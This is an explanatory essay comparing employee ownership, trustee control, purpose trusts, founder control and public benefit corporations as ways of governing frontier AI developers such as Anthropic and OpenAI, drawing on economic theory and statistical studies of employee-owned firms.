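# Employee ownership, trustee control and purpose trusts as governance structures for frontier AI developers

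## Who can control a company, and why the question arises for AI developers

Employee ownership, trustee control and founder control are three ways of governing a company without giving outside investors the deciding votes. All three predate the AI industry, but they matter now to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because two of the best known have adopted versions of them. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, has separate share classes for a trust, its founders, its employees, investors and business partners, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes.

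### Residual earnings and control rights

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, the legal scholar Hansmann (2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who have both the right to control the firm and the right to its residual earnings. Residual earnings are what remains of the firm's income after it has paid staff, suppliers, lenders and everyone else with a fixed claim. In a company with shares, control rights are mostly votes. Shareholders elect the directors and approve fundamental changes such as mergers and amendments to the charter, the company's founding rules, as Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting* explains. The directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Hansmann counts shareholders' voting rights as control even where thousands of scattered shareholders use them so weakly that the managers in effect appoint themselves.

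The right to choose a company's board can be separated from the right to its residual earnings. Suppose a bakery has 100 shares and takes in $1 million a year. It pays $900,000 to its bakers, flour merchant, landlord and bank, leaving residual earnings of $100,000. If outside investors hold all the shares, with one vote per share, they choose the board and receive the $100,000. If the founder instead keeps ten of the shares, and each of hers carries ten votes, she has 100 votes to the investors' 90. She then chooses the board but receives only $10,000 of the earnings.

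The bakery could instead issue one more share to a trust, with no claim on profit but with the right to appoint three of the five directors. The investors' dividends would not change, but the trustees would choose most of the board. Alternatively, a retirement trust could buy every share on the bakers' behalf, so that the bakers receive the earnings while a trustee votes the shares.

Company law allows these arrangements. In Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter sets a different rule, under the Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2024). Most firms still keep control and the right to earnings together. Hansmann argues that this is because people who control a firm but have no claim on its earnings have little incentive to run it efficiently. He describes nonprofits, which separate the two rights completely,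 as firms without owners. By that standard, the bakery's trustees would not be its owners, even though they control it.

### Employees, trustees and founders

Employee ownership means that staff hold a firm's shares, directly or through a trust, with or without voting rights. The American form is the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a retirement trust that holds company shares for employees. The British form is the employee ownership trust, which holds a controlling stake for all employees as a group. In a worker co-operative, the members are the people who work there, and membership gives them votes and a share of the earnings. Hansmann thinks co-operatives are less unusual than they sound, because an investor-owned company is also a kind of co-operative, in which the members supply capital.

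Staff can also hold votes by owning shares in an ordinary corporation. When Ginkgo Bioworks, a synthetic biology company, went public in 2021, it made shares with extra votes available to all its employees. These convert to ordinary shares when the holder leaves the company or sells them. Griffin (2025), in *Who should control AI?*, presents Ginkgo as a model for AI companies, though she reports that its founders still owned most of the employee stock.

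Under trustee control, people with no personal claim on the profits hold the deciding votes and must use them for a stated end. They can do this through an industrial foundation or a purpose trust. An industrial foundation is a self-governing foundation that controls a business company, and is common in Denmark and Germany. A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them, so a purpose trust needs someone else with the power to go to court. Most American states now allow purpose trusts, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter.

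Under founder control, the founders or chief executive control a company because their share of the votes is larger than their share of the capital. This usually rests on supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. An opinion from the Delaware Courts describes the common pattern, in which the public buys shares with one vote and insiders keep shares with ten. At that ratio, insiders can outvote everyone else with about 9.1% of the shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They reach a majority of the general votes through a single special share instead.

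### The public benefit corporation

The public benefit corporation, which often comes up in the same discussions, is an American for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. The form does not determine who chooses those directors. Delaware created it in 2013 and in 2020 abolished the supermajority vote that a company had needed to convert into or out of it, as the law firm Cooley (2026) recounts.

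Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation's charter must name at least one specific benefit. The board must balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Cooley explains that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may weigh other people's interests only so far as this advances the stockholders' financial interests.

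How much the difference matters in practice is open to dispute. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites scholars who regard the form as nearly redundant, because courts seldom question the decisions of any board that acts carefully and without a conflict of interest. A Delaware ruling of July 2026 suggests that the form can matter when control of a company shifts. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, had approved converting debt into shares, which would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, claiming that the responsible committee had passed over alternatives worth more to them. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to maximise stockholder value in such a deal.

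The conversion would leave the balancing duty of MPower's directors unchanged, but it would give two lenders nearly 85% of the company and presumably the choice of its next board. The statute adds no rule about who appoints directors, so ordinary corporate law still applies, and whoever has the votes under the charter chooses the people who do the balancing. Those people have wide discretion, because an informed and disinterested decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balance.

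Frontier developers that are public benefit corporations have different arrangements for control. The Future of Life Institute's survey of developers' legal structures lists Anthropic as a public benefit corporation with a trust that appoints directors, and OpenAI's for-profit arm as one under a foundation. Google DeepMind and Meta are ordinary for-profit businesses. Elon Musk's xAI, a Nevada company, became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024 by amending its charter. The xAI case shows that people with enough votes to change a company's charter can remove its public benefit duty.

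### Harm to outsiders, and the need for capital

Most companies' decisions affect strangers to some degree, but the harm that frontier AI developers could cause is unusually wide. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* lists biased outputs, eroded privacy, and malicious use for terrorism, disinformation or oppression. It adds the more contested possibility that a superintelligent system might pursue goals at odds with human wellbeing. The people harmed may not be investors, staff or customers. Hansmann observes that a firm's owners are nearly always among its suppliers or customers, so a stranger harmed by a model will normally have neither a vote in the company nor a contract with it.

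A traditional view, which the economist Milton Friedman made famous, is that companies should earn money within the law and leave social damage to governments and private charity. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this view when the harm can be separated from the business but reject it when it cannot. In their example, shareholders who worry about mass killings may achieve less by donating their dividends to gun control than Walmart would by not selling high-capacity gun magazines. The harm from releasing a dangerous AI model also looks inseparable from the business if nobody can undo it afterwards at reasonable cost.

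The other reason is money. OpenAI's founders hoped for $1 billion in donations when they set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, but three years later, Griffin writes, it had raised $137 million. Anthropic's listing and the private share sales that accompanied it brought in more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is more than sixty times the company's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026, which was $1.6 billion. A company that raises so much has to offer its investors something, and they ordinarily want a return.

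Hart and Zingales call it "amoral drift" when a company with a social aim loses that aim under this kind of pressure. In their original version, the drift happens through takeovers. They give the example of a company that can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. The clean choice is better for society, with a net gain of $100 against $90. Shareholders would vote for the clean choice if they counted the pollution at more than five-sixths of its true cost.

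Now suppose that a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the clean company and announces that, if he wins, he will buy out any holdouts at $110. A small shareholder knows that her own shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds. If it fails, she has sold for $120 what she can buy back for $100. If it succeeds, she gets $120 instead of $110. So she sells, and so does everyone else, including people who would have voted against the bidder's plans. He pays $120 for a company that will earn him $150. A well-meaning buyer would lose money on the reverse trade, paying $150 for the dirty company and having one worth $100 after cleaning it up, so the market for control pushes clean companies to become dirty but not dirty companies to become clean.

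Hart and Zingales concede that court decisions and takeover defences have largely ended such bids in the United States. They think some drift may persist anyway, because boards and fund managers believe, wrongly in their view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that a company can face pressure for growth even when its board is shielded from shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic, both private when the chapter appeared, had taken care to shield their boards in this way. But like most start-ups, they could not pay entirely in cash for the scarce researchers and enormous computing power they depended on, so they paid partly in shares or other claims on future profit. The chapter calls the employees and technology suppliers who hold these claims "superstakeholders". They want growth as much as any investor does, and they can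 also cripple the company by walking away. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The chapter attributes this to pressure from superstakeholders, though its account is admittedly speculative.

Anthropic's listing has since brought in many outside shareholders, but it has not exposed the company to the takeover in Hart and Zingales's model. Based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a bidder who bought every share offered to the public would have only 49.9% of the general votes, and would not appoint the majority of the board. If drift happens at Anthropic, the more likely cause is the wish to raise more capital and to keep staff whose wealth now moves with the share price.

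### Four positions

People who want to improve on the ordinary investor-controlled company disagree about who should have the votes. Griffin argues that employees should elect the board, because the people who build the technology understand its dangers best and have often been the ones to speak out. Supporters of trustee control argue that only people with nothing to gain from the profits can be trusted to give them up when safety requires it. Supporters of founder control argue that founders know the mission and care about it most. Anthropic's filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, called its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Others would leave investors in control and rely on stronger public law to restrain what the company does to everyone else.

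The *Harvard Law Review* chapter leans towards public law, or at least warns citizens who believe AI poses serious threats not to leave the problem to private arrangements. Hart and Zingales are less confident in the political process and would have shareholders vote on company policy themselves.

The sharpest disagreement is about employees. Griffin treats employee shareholders as the best safeguard a developer has, while the superstakeholder account treats them as a main source of the drift. Each of the other positions also depends on a guess about how people will behave, whether that trustees will use their powers, that founders will stay committed to the mission when it costs them money, or that legislators will keep pace with the technology. Economic theory, statistics on firms that have tried these forms, company histories, trust and company law, and the records of OpenAI and Anthropic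 all bear on those guesses, and each of the four positions has to be tested against all of this evidence.

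## What economic theory predicts about each kind of owner

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Hansmann argues that ownership tends to go to the group that can hold it at the lowest total cost to everyone who deals with the firm. He uses this to explain why investors own most large companies, rather than employees, customers or suppliers, and draws fairly definite conclusions about employees from it. Theory about trustees and founders is less developed, and much of the argument about them depends on what they personally gain or lose from a decision.

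### The costs of contracts and the costs of ownership

Everyone who sells to a firm or buys from it, including its staff and lenders, either owns the firm or relies on a contract with it. Contracts protect people poorly when they have nowhere else to go or cannot check what they are getting. Hansmann recounts that early in the twentieth century, American farmers could not judge what was in the fertiliser they bought, and investor-owned producers took advantage of them. Farmer-owned co-operatives took over the trade. Investors regained it once buyers could verify quality, partly because of federal disclosure rules.

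Ownership has costs too, because owners bear the risk of the business, supervise its managers and have to agree with one another. Hansmann looks for the group whose ownership would make total costs lowest. For each group, he adds what it would cost that group to own the firm to what it would cost everyone else to deal with the firm by contract.

Suppose investors could govern a hypothetical firm for $2 million a year, while its staff and customers would lose $5 million by dealing with a company they did not own, for a total cost of $7 million. If the staff owned the firm, its lenders and customers would lose only $3 million, but disputes among the staff would raise the cost of governing to $6 million, for a total of $9 million. Investors should own this firm because the total cost is lower. If the staff all did the same job and could govern for $3 million, the total under staff ownership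 would fall to $6 million, and they should own it instead.

Hansmann expects competition to push firms towards the type of owner that gives the lowest total costs, so long as ownership is easy to transfer and law and taxes do not interfere. But his total excludes costs to people who have no dealings with the firm, so an ownership structure can be efficient in his sense and still leave them badly exposed to harm.

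### Why employee owners need similar interests

Hansmann thinks the most plausible explanation of employee ownership is that it protects staff from their own employer. People who have spent years learning one firm's clients and procedures are worth less to other firms, which also cannot easily tell how good they are, so their employer can underpay them. This reasoning alone does not explain why lawyers often own their firms while the senior staff of large manufacturers seldom do, since the manufacturers' staff are probably more tied to their employer.

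Hansmann argues that lawyers who own their firm can govern it together easily because they do nearly the same work with little hierarchy. They also need little capital. Bus drivers who own their company are in a similar position. Avoiding quarrels can take priority over other goals. For example, leading law firms once commonly divided earnings among partners strictly by age, which removed any financial reward for working harder.

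A frontier developer looks more like the manufacturer. Its researchers, salespeople and security staff do different jobs and presumably want different things from the company. Its researchers can also leave for a rival, so they need ownership less as protection. Giving everyone the same kind of share would reduce disagreement, because everyone's shares would rise and fall in value by the same proportion. But it would also give employees the same financial interest as investors, making them less likely to vote differently from investors.

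When owners disagree, voting can produce poor decisions. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership*, compared a co-operative with a firm run by an outside owner. If the members rank their options in the same order, they vote unanimously for the best one. An outside owner typically caters to the marginal customer, who is close to leaving, at the expense of the average customer. But if the members' rankings differ, the median voter decides the outcome, and that voter's wishes may be far from the average. For example, a proposal that brings three members $1,000 each and costs two others $5,000 each would pass by three votes to two, although the group would lose $7,000 overall.

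In Hart and Moore's model, the outside owner makes the best decisions when competition is perfect. A co-operative typically does not, partly because its members use any cost advantage to shield themselves from competitive pressure. Hart and Moore had a consumer co-operative in mind, so these results extend to employees only by analogy.

Kremer (1997), in *Why are Worker Cooperatives So Rare?*, applied the median-voter problem to pay. In his model, members pay for equipment before they know how able each of them will be, then vote on how far pay should rise with output. If the median member is less able than the average, the majority votes for flatter pay, which weakens everyone's incentive to work hard. The most able people would quit an investor-owned firm that flattened pay this way, but they hesitate to leave the co-operative because they would lose the dividends on the money they put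 in.

Kremer's condition, that average productivity exceeds the median, probably holds at a company where a few researchers are exceptionally productive. The rest of his account fits less well, because employees who can keep or sell their shares when they leave forfeit little. Under flat pay, the best researchers would more likely go to a competitor.

Skillman and Dow (2005), in *Collective Choice and Control Rights in Firms*, think Hansmann described the problem without identifying its cause. Finance theory gives conditions under which all shareholders want a firm to maximise its value, and in principle the same reasoning could apply to workers who traded membership shares. Skillman and Dow argue that the conditions fail for workers because they cannot move between firms as easily as investors can move money. An investor who dislikes a company's plans can sell and buy something else, but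 a worker may have to move house or find an employer who needs her skills.

They also find that investors can take over a worker-run firm, even one that makes efficient decisions, unless its members are nearly unanimous, whereas investor-run firms often withstand takeover by workers. On their account, the rarity of employee control is weak evidence that employees govern badly.

### Late returns, concentrated savings and outside capital

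Employees who expect to leave a firm may undervalue returns that arrive after they have gone, which economists call the horizon problem. Furubotn and Pejovich described it in 1970 with Yugoslavia in mind, where workers elected the councils that governed their companies but "society" owned the capital (Putterman 2006, *Labor-Managed Firms*). Ignoring interest, a machine that costs $100,000 and brings in $30,000 a year for five years returns $150,000 and is worth buying. But workers who will retire in two years would see only $60,000 of that, and would rather have the $100,000 as pay.

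Jensen and Meckling (1979), in *Rights and Production Functions*, argued that what a firm can produce depends on the rights people have in it as well as on its labour and machines. They compared arrangements including co-operatives, professional partnerships, ordinary corporations and firms legally barred from issuing common stock, and criticised the claim that labour-managed firms are efficient.

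In *On some alleged ‘problems’ and alleged ‘solutions’ in the labor-managed firm literature*, Ellerman (2018) defends workplace democracy but accepts that the horizon problem is real. He attributes it to members' lack of any claim on reinvested profits, a property arrangement that has little to do with who votes. The Mondragon co-operatives in Spain deal with the problem by keeping a capital account for each member, so that departing members can recover what the firm retained on their behalf.

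Another remedy is to let departing members sell their places at a price that reflects future earnings. Ellerman dislikes this remedy because newcomers often cannot afford the price. Employees with listed shares already have something close to it, since the market price reflects what investors expect the company to earn later. The horizon problem should therefore be mild at a listed AI developer, at least for profits. It can remain for harm to outsiders, because an employee loses no money from harm that appears only after she has sold and that buyers did not foresee.

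Employee ownership also concentrates risk. If the firm fails, its staff lose their wages and their savings together. Putterman suspects that even in a society where workers held most of the wealth, they would prefer to spread it over many companies. Hansmann doubts that risk has much effect on who owns firms. American grain farmers often stake nearly everything on one crop in a volatile market, and large investor-owned farms, which could bear that risk far more easily, have never displaced them. For an AI developer, how the risk affects employees' votes is a greater concern than whether they will accept it. Employees whose savings are mostly in the company's shares have a strong reason to oppose anything that lowers the share price.

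Few workforces could finance a large company themselves. Putterman argues that outside investors almost always want control in exchange for their money, because so much of their return depends on decisions made after they invest. Anthropic's public investors accepted a minority of the general votes, but they may refuse those terms from a company in less demand.

### How co-operatives turn into ordinary firms

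Some economists predict that even successful co-operatives will disappear. In a hypothetical co-operative, ten members each earn $100,000 a year, in a town where the going wage for the same work is $60,000. One member retires. If the others admit a new member, their income stays the same. If they hire an employee at $60,000 instead, they divide the $40,000 difference among the nine of them, and each gains about $4,400. They have the same incentive at each later retirement. Ben-Ner and Miyazaki each formalised this argument in 1984, and Putterman notes that in the extreme case a single member remains as proprietor.

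Few co-operatives have followed that path exactly. *Do worker cooperatives degenerate?* reports that worker-managed firms in Uruguay did not hire in the way these models predict, though the country's institutions may partly explain this. There is stronger evidence for outright sale. Members of plywood co-operatives in the American Northwest sold their firms to private owners and became employees, and Skillman and Dow list partnerships in advertising, investment banking and health care whose partners sold to investors.

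Olsen (2013) argues instead that co-operatives are rare because people seldom start them. In his reading, research on survival does not show them failing more often than other firms. Workers lack money and credit, and a founder can usually do better by keeping the firm. If Olsen is right, an AI developer that already has money and employee shareholders has overcome much of the difficulty of forming a co-operative.

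Employees' voting power can still shrink without anyone deciding to end it. If shares lose their extra votes when staff leave or sell them, as at Ginkgo, the company has to keep issuing new high-vote shares to maintain employee control. Otherwise control passes to those who stay longest and sell least, who may well be the founders.

### Trustees

Hansmann's account of nonprofits helps explain why anyone would give control to people with no claim on the profits. A donor who pays for food in a distant famine cannot see whether it arrives. If the charity had owners, they could pocket the money, so sensible donors would give nothing. Barring the charity from distributing profits makes its promise to deliver the food more believable. The public similarly cannot tell whether an AI developer has tested a model properly. A trustee who says the model is ready is easier to believe if she earns nothing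 from an early release.

The same arrangement removes a reason for managers to work hard. Hansmann thinks nonprofit managers have weaker motives, such as pride and identification with the organisation's goals. Competition does not correct a nonprofit as it would a normal firm, because a nonprofit can survive indefinitely while earning nothing on its capital. American nonprofit savings banks, for example, lasted long after regulation and deposit insurance had removed the need for them. Hansmann does not consider this fatal. He cites evidence that Danish companies under industrial foundations perform about as well as investor-controlled ones, and suggests that having a foundation oversee a separate business company may help.

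Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, distinguishes two reasons a company might release something dangerous. Its directors may have a financial conflict of interest, or they may not understand the danger. Disinterested outsiders reduce the conflict, but they usually know less than the people building the product. Weiss adds that investors, large technology partners and founders have leverage regardless of the voting rules, because the company needs their money, computing power and knowledge. A trustee may give in to them if she thinks the company will otherwise collapse.

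A company could instead leave insiders in charge and cap what they can earn, as OpenAI once did. Weiss doubts this would make them more careful. Investors near their cap gain little if stricter safety standards make the company more valuable in ten years, so they may prefer to take the money now.

### Founders

Founders are likely to understand the technology better than any outside director, and a small group of them can settle differences by talking. Hansmann observes that firms with two or three owners often combine quite different interests. He is unsure how quickly this breaks down as the number of owners grows, but mentions five or six as a possible limit. Anthropic has seven co-founders, slightly more than that, though they have far more in common than the financier and manager in his typical partnership.

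A founder who controls a firm can spend other owners' money on her own projects and keep her job. The bakery founder in the earlier example has 10% of the shares and a majority of the votes. If she spends $50,000 of the firm's money on a project that only she cares about, her share of the cost is $5,000 and the other owners lose $45,000. She will go ahead if the project is worth $6,000 to her, and the other owners cannot vote her out.

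The same arithmetic can favour the public. If the founder cares about strangers, she can spend $50,000 on protecting them at a personal cost of $5,000. Founder control therefore magnifies the effect of whatever the founder wants, and outsiders have to rely on her character and judgment. They may have to do so for a long time, because she keeps her votes even if her views change or her knowledge goes out of date. Hansmann cites one study in which larger voting blocks held by managers were associated with worse company performance, and suggests that conflict between managers and other shareholders may be the reason.

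### An invented example: delaying a release

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model. Delay would reduce the company's value by 5%, or $50 billion, but it would also remove a 1% chance that the model causes $10 trillion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm avoided is $100 billion, so society would gain a net $50 billion from waiting. Three people with a say in the decision face very different costs from delay.

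| | Stake in the company | Personal loss from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Founder | $15 billion | $750 million |
| Trustee whose pay does not depend on results | None | None |

If the harm fell evenly on 8 billion people, each would lose $1,250, and removing a 1% chance of it would be worth $12.50 to each. If they considered only their own interests, the employee and the founder should oppose the delay and the trustee should mildly favour it. The founder would lose 3,000 times as much as the employee, but both would lose 5% of their holding. The employee may feel the loss more, since the founder would still have $14.25 billion.

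Very little concern for strangers would change their minds. If the founder alone could decide, he should choose delay as long as he values a dollar of harm to other people at more than three-quarters of a cent. For an employee with the deciding vote, the threshold is one four-thousandth of a cent. Her vote is unlikely to be decisive, but that reduces her expected loss and the expected benefit to strangers by the same proportion, so it gives her no reason to switch sides. It does leave her with little reason to spend time studying the test results.

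The example assumes that everyone knows the odds of disaster. In reality people would argue about them, and the answer depends heavily on them. At a 0.5% chance of disaster, the costs and benefits of the delay are equal, and below that the delay does more harm than good. The employees who ran the tests may have the best estimate of the odds. The trustee probably gets her estimate from managers whose own shares would lose value if she ordered a delay.

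These figures also leave out the damage a disaster would do to the company itself. If lawsuits and lost reputation would wipe out the company, and the share price does not yet reflect that risk, releasing now carries a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion. This expected loss of $10 billion reduces the net cost of delay to shareholders from $50 billion to $40 billion. Delay would then cost the employee $200,000 and the founder $600 million. The risk of lawsuits and lost reputation narrows the gap between private and public interests in this example but leaves a large gap, because shareholders can lose at most the $1 trillion their shares are worth.

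A founder's convictions could lead him either to delay a model or to release it. If he started the company to make AI safe, he might accept the $750 million loss without much regret. He might also believe that a careless rival will release a similar model if he waits. If the rival would bring back more than half of the risk, the delay is no longer worth its cost. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether he had reached that conclusion honestly or because it saved him $750 million.

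The trustee has no such temptation, but on these figures she has hardly any reason to get the decision right. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, a delay would prevent $10 billion of expected harm at a cost of $50 billion, and she would still lose nothing by ordering it. If the chance were 1% and she let the release go ahead without reading the safety report, she would bear the same $12.50 of expected harm as everyone else. Her reason to read the report has to come from pride in doing the job well, or from someone with the power to make her do it.

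## Statistical studies of employee-owned firms

Researchers have mostly asked whether employee ownership makes firms more productive or profitable. On average, firms with employee ownership do slightly better, but in most samples employees have a modest financial stake and little power over the board. Results vary more where employees have many of the votes. One study of listed American companies found lower market values and less investment, while another found that Uruguayan co-operatives outlasted ordinary firms.

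### The average effect on performance

O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016), in *Employee ownership and firm performance*, combined the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis of 102 samples, about two-thirds of them American, covering 56,984 firms. They gave larger samples more weight, left out plans restricted to executives, and counted only financial results, such as profit, productivity and sales growth. The average correlation between employee ownership and performance was 0.04.

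With a correlation of 0.04, knowing that a firm is employee-owned is almost no help in predicting how well it is doing. A correlation of 1 would mean that employee ownership and performance always rise together in exact proportion, and 0 would mean that they have no such tendency. Squaring 0.04 gives 0.0016, so employee ownership accounts for about 0.16% of the variation in performance among firms. Suppose that 100 of 200 firms are employee-owned. If the correlation between being employee-owned and being in the better-performing half is 0.04, that half contains 52 employee-owned firms and 48 others.

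O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that a firm with $1 million in profits could gain $40,000, but this mistakes a correlation of 0.04 for a 4% increase. The gain in dollars depends on how widely profits vary among comparable firms. If the standard deviation of their profits, a measure of spread, were $500,000, one standard deviation more employee ownership would be associated with about $20,000 more profit, or $80,000 if it were $2 million.

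The same paper also reports much larger figures, which are not adjusted for firm size or any other factor. Firms with employee ownership scored 35% higher than other firms across 36 studies, and performance rose by 32% after adoption across another 14. O'Boyle and colleagues advise caution in using these figures.

The average correlation is small but probably not zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.05. O'Boyle and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.03 and 0.10 in 80% of settings, so employee ownership may be associated with slightly worse performance in some of them. The correlation was 0.02 in American samples and 0.06 elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. It did not differ significantly between listed and private companies, or between plans that gave staff shares and plans that gave them options to buy shares. Among the 37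 samples that recorded the size of the employees' stake, a larger stake was not associated with a stronger correlation.

IZA World of Labor's *Does employee ownership improve performance?* links employee ownership to better productivity, pay, job stability and survival across more than 100 studies, but notes that the effects vary and that causation is hard to establish. *The Role of Employee Ownership, Financial Participation, and Decision-Making* (Del Sordo, 2024) describes the performance effects as slightly positive, often marginal, and dependent on the firm and the country.

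### Why firms adopt employee ownership

Causation is hard to establish because firms choose whether to adopt employee ownership, and those already doing well can more easily afford to give shares to their staff. NCEO, an American employee-ownership organisation, acknowledges that companies with ESOPs may perform better simply because only solid performers can set one up. It considers the best studies to be those that compare a company's performance before and after adoption with that of similar companies over the same years.

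Suppose a company's return on its assets rises from 10% to 13% after it adopts an ESOP. If similar companies without one rose from 10% to 12% in the same period, two points of the increase probably came from the economy or the industry, and at most one point came from the ESOP. Even that point could be due to a new chief executive who arrived at the same time.

O'Boyle and colleagues' data included 23 samples that compared firms before and after they adopted employee ownership. The average correlation between employee ownership and firm performance was 0.06 in these samples and 0.03 in the rest, though the difference was not significant. If the correlation arose entirely because strong firms choose employee ownership, it should have been smaller in the before-and-after samples. It was not, which is some evidence that employee ownership itself improves performance, but a before-and-after comparison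 cannot separate the effect of the ownership plan from the effects of other changes made alongside it.

A company's reason for adopting a plan also matters. *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (Kim and Ouimet, 2014) found that small ESOPs, with less than 5% of the shares, benefited both employees and shareholders at firms with moderately sized workforces. The effects were weaker at firms with so many employees that each could leave the extra effort to others. If 100 people share a 5% stake equally, an extra $1 million of profit is worth $500 to each. If 10,000 people share it, each gets $5.

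Some large ESOPs also raised productivity and pay, but Kim and Ouimet found that the average effect was small, because companies often adopt large plans for reasons other than motivating staff. A company may want shares held by people likely to side with management in a takeover fight, or may offer shares in return for pay cuts, as United Airlines did. The small average effect may therefore reflect the trouble companies were in when they adopted large plans, and it does not show that a large stake motivates people less than a small one.

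The benefit Kim and Ouimet found in small plans is also weak evidence about the effects of employee control, because a plan with 4% of the shares can make staff care about profits without giving them a realistic chance of replacing the board. At a frontier developer with thousands of staff, shares probably do more to attract and keep people than to make each of them work harder.

### Listed companies where employees have a large vote

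Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck (2005), in *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance*, studied companies where employees had enough votes to influence decisions. They read the 1995 proxy statements (documents sent to shareholders before a vote) of more than 2,000 listed American companies and found 226 in which employees had controlled at least 5% of the votes since 1990 or earlier. They excluded companies whose managers voted the employees' shares, because employees there owned shares but did not control the votes. The median employee holding was 10.6%, and employees were the largest block of shareholders in the typical company.

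Faleye and colleagues compared these companies with 1,888 others between 1995 and 2001. The averages differed considerably even before any statistical adjustment.

| Average, 1995–2001 | Employees vote at least 5% | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tobin's q | 1.02 | 1.43 |
| Capital spending, as a share of property, plant and equipment | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Research and development, as a share of assets | 1.3% | 3.1% |
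| Year-to-year variation in return on assets (standard deviation) | 3.5% | 5.5% |

Tobin's q is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets in the accounts. It tends to be high when investors expect the company to use its assets well. After adjusting for industry, size, debt, past performance and other features, Faleye and colleagues found that an extra ten percentage points of employee votes was associated with a q about 0.16 lower. They describe this as a 16% reduction, but it is about 11% of the other companies' average. At companies where employees had at least 20% of the votes, q was 0.53 lower, although there were only 23 such companies.

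Current profitability did not differ significantly after the adjustments. The lower market values therefore seem to reflect what investors expected from these companies later, which fits with their lower capital spending. The companies also grew more slowly, created fewer jobs and were less productive. After adjustment, the finding on research held only among companies that reported some research spending, so it is weaker than the table suggests.

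Faleye and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that employees have wages to protect as well as shares. Suppose an employee has $10,000 in shares, and the company is considering a project with a 60% chance of doubling their value and a 40% chance of bankrupting the company. The shares would gain $2,000 on average, so an investor with no job at the company might support the project. But if bankruptcy would also cost the employee $20,000 in wages, she would lose $8,000 in wages on average, and she should vote against it.

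An employee of a frontier developer could have $5 million in shares. The same project would then earn her an average of $1 million as a shareholder. Even if losing her job would cost her $200,000, the expected loss would be only $80,000. She might still refuse for fear of losing most of her savings, but her wages would no longer be the main reason. The caution that Faleye and colleagues observed may therefore be much weaker at a company where most of the staff's wealth comes from shares.

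Selection could also explain some of their results. A company with poor prospects might hand out shares because it cannot afford raises. Faleye and colleagues tried to address this by requiring the employee stake to be at least five years old and by adjusting for profits in 1985–89. They also looked at how each company's q had changed since those years, and again found a worse record where employees had a large vote. A permanent difference between the two groups is therefore a less likely explanation, but companies that expected slower growth in the 1990s may already have been more willing to give employees a large stake.

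### Worker-managed firms in Uruguay

If employee control makes firms invest too little or avoid necessary changes, employee-controlled firms might fail more often. In *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (2013), Burdín tested this with Uruguayan social security records from 1997 to 2009. His sample contained 29,125 new firms, including 223 worker-managed co-operatives. Each co-operative member had one vote in an assembly that elected a council, and the council usually chose the managers. Burdín counted a co-operative as worker-managed only if it started with at most one hired employee for every five members.

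About 40% of the worker-managed firms closed during the period, compared with 53% of the conventional ones. But the two groups differed in other ways. The law required co-operatives to have at least six members, while most conventional firms started with fewer than six workers. Very small firms tend to fail more often. Co-operatives also paid no employer payroll tax on their members.

When Burdín excluded firms with fewer than six workers and adjusted for the tax difference, worker-managed firms still had a 29% lower hazard of closing. The hazard is the chance that a surviving firm will close in the next short period. If 100 of 1,000 conventional firms of a certain age closed in a year, about 71 of 1,000 comparable worker-managed firms would close.

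Most Uruguayan co-operatives hold their assets collectively, and fewer than 10% have individual shares. Members have a say in the firm and a share of its current income, but they usually cannot sell their part of its future earnings. The horizon problem should be worst under this arrangement, yet these firms survived longer than conventional ones. Burdín links their survival to steadier employment. Their staff numbers varied less than those of conventional firms and their wages varied more, which suggests that members accepted lower pay in bad years to avoid layoffs.

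The survival advantage came from services, where the hazard was 46% lower. Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport. He notes that service firms need less physical capital, and that theory predicts worker-managed firms will do best in such industries. A frontier developer needs enormous amounts of capital, so it has more in common with manufacturing and transport firms.

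These firms were not randomly assigned to be co-operatives, and their founders may have been unusually committed. Burdín adjusted for the year each firm started, because people form more co-operatives in recessions, and used models that allow for unrecorded differences between firms. The lower hazard persisted. The result was also much the same when he excluded co-operatives that came to rely heavily on hired staff, which might have survived only by turning into ordinary firms.

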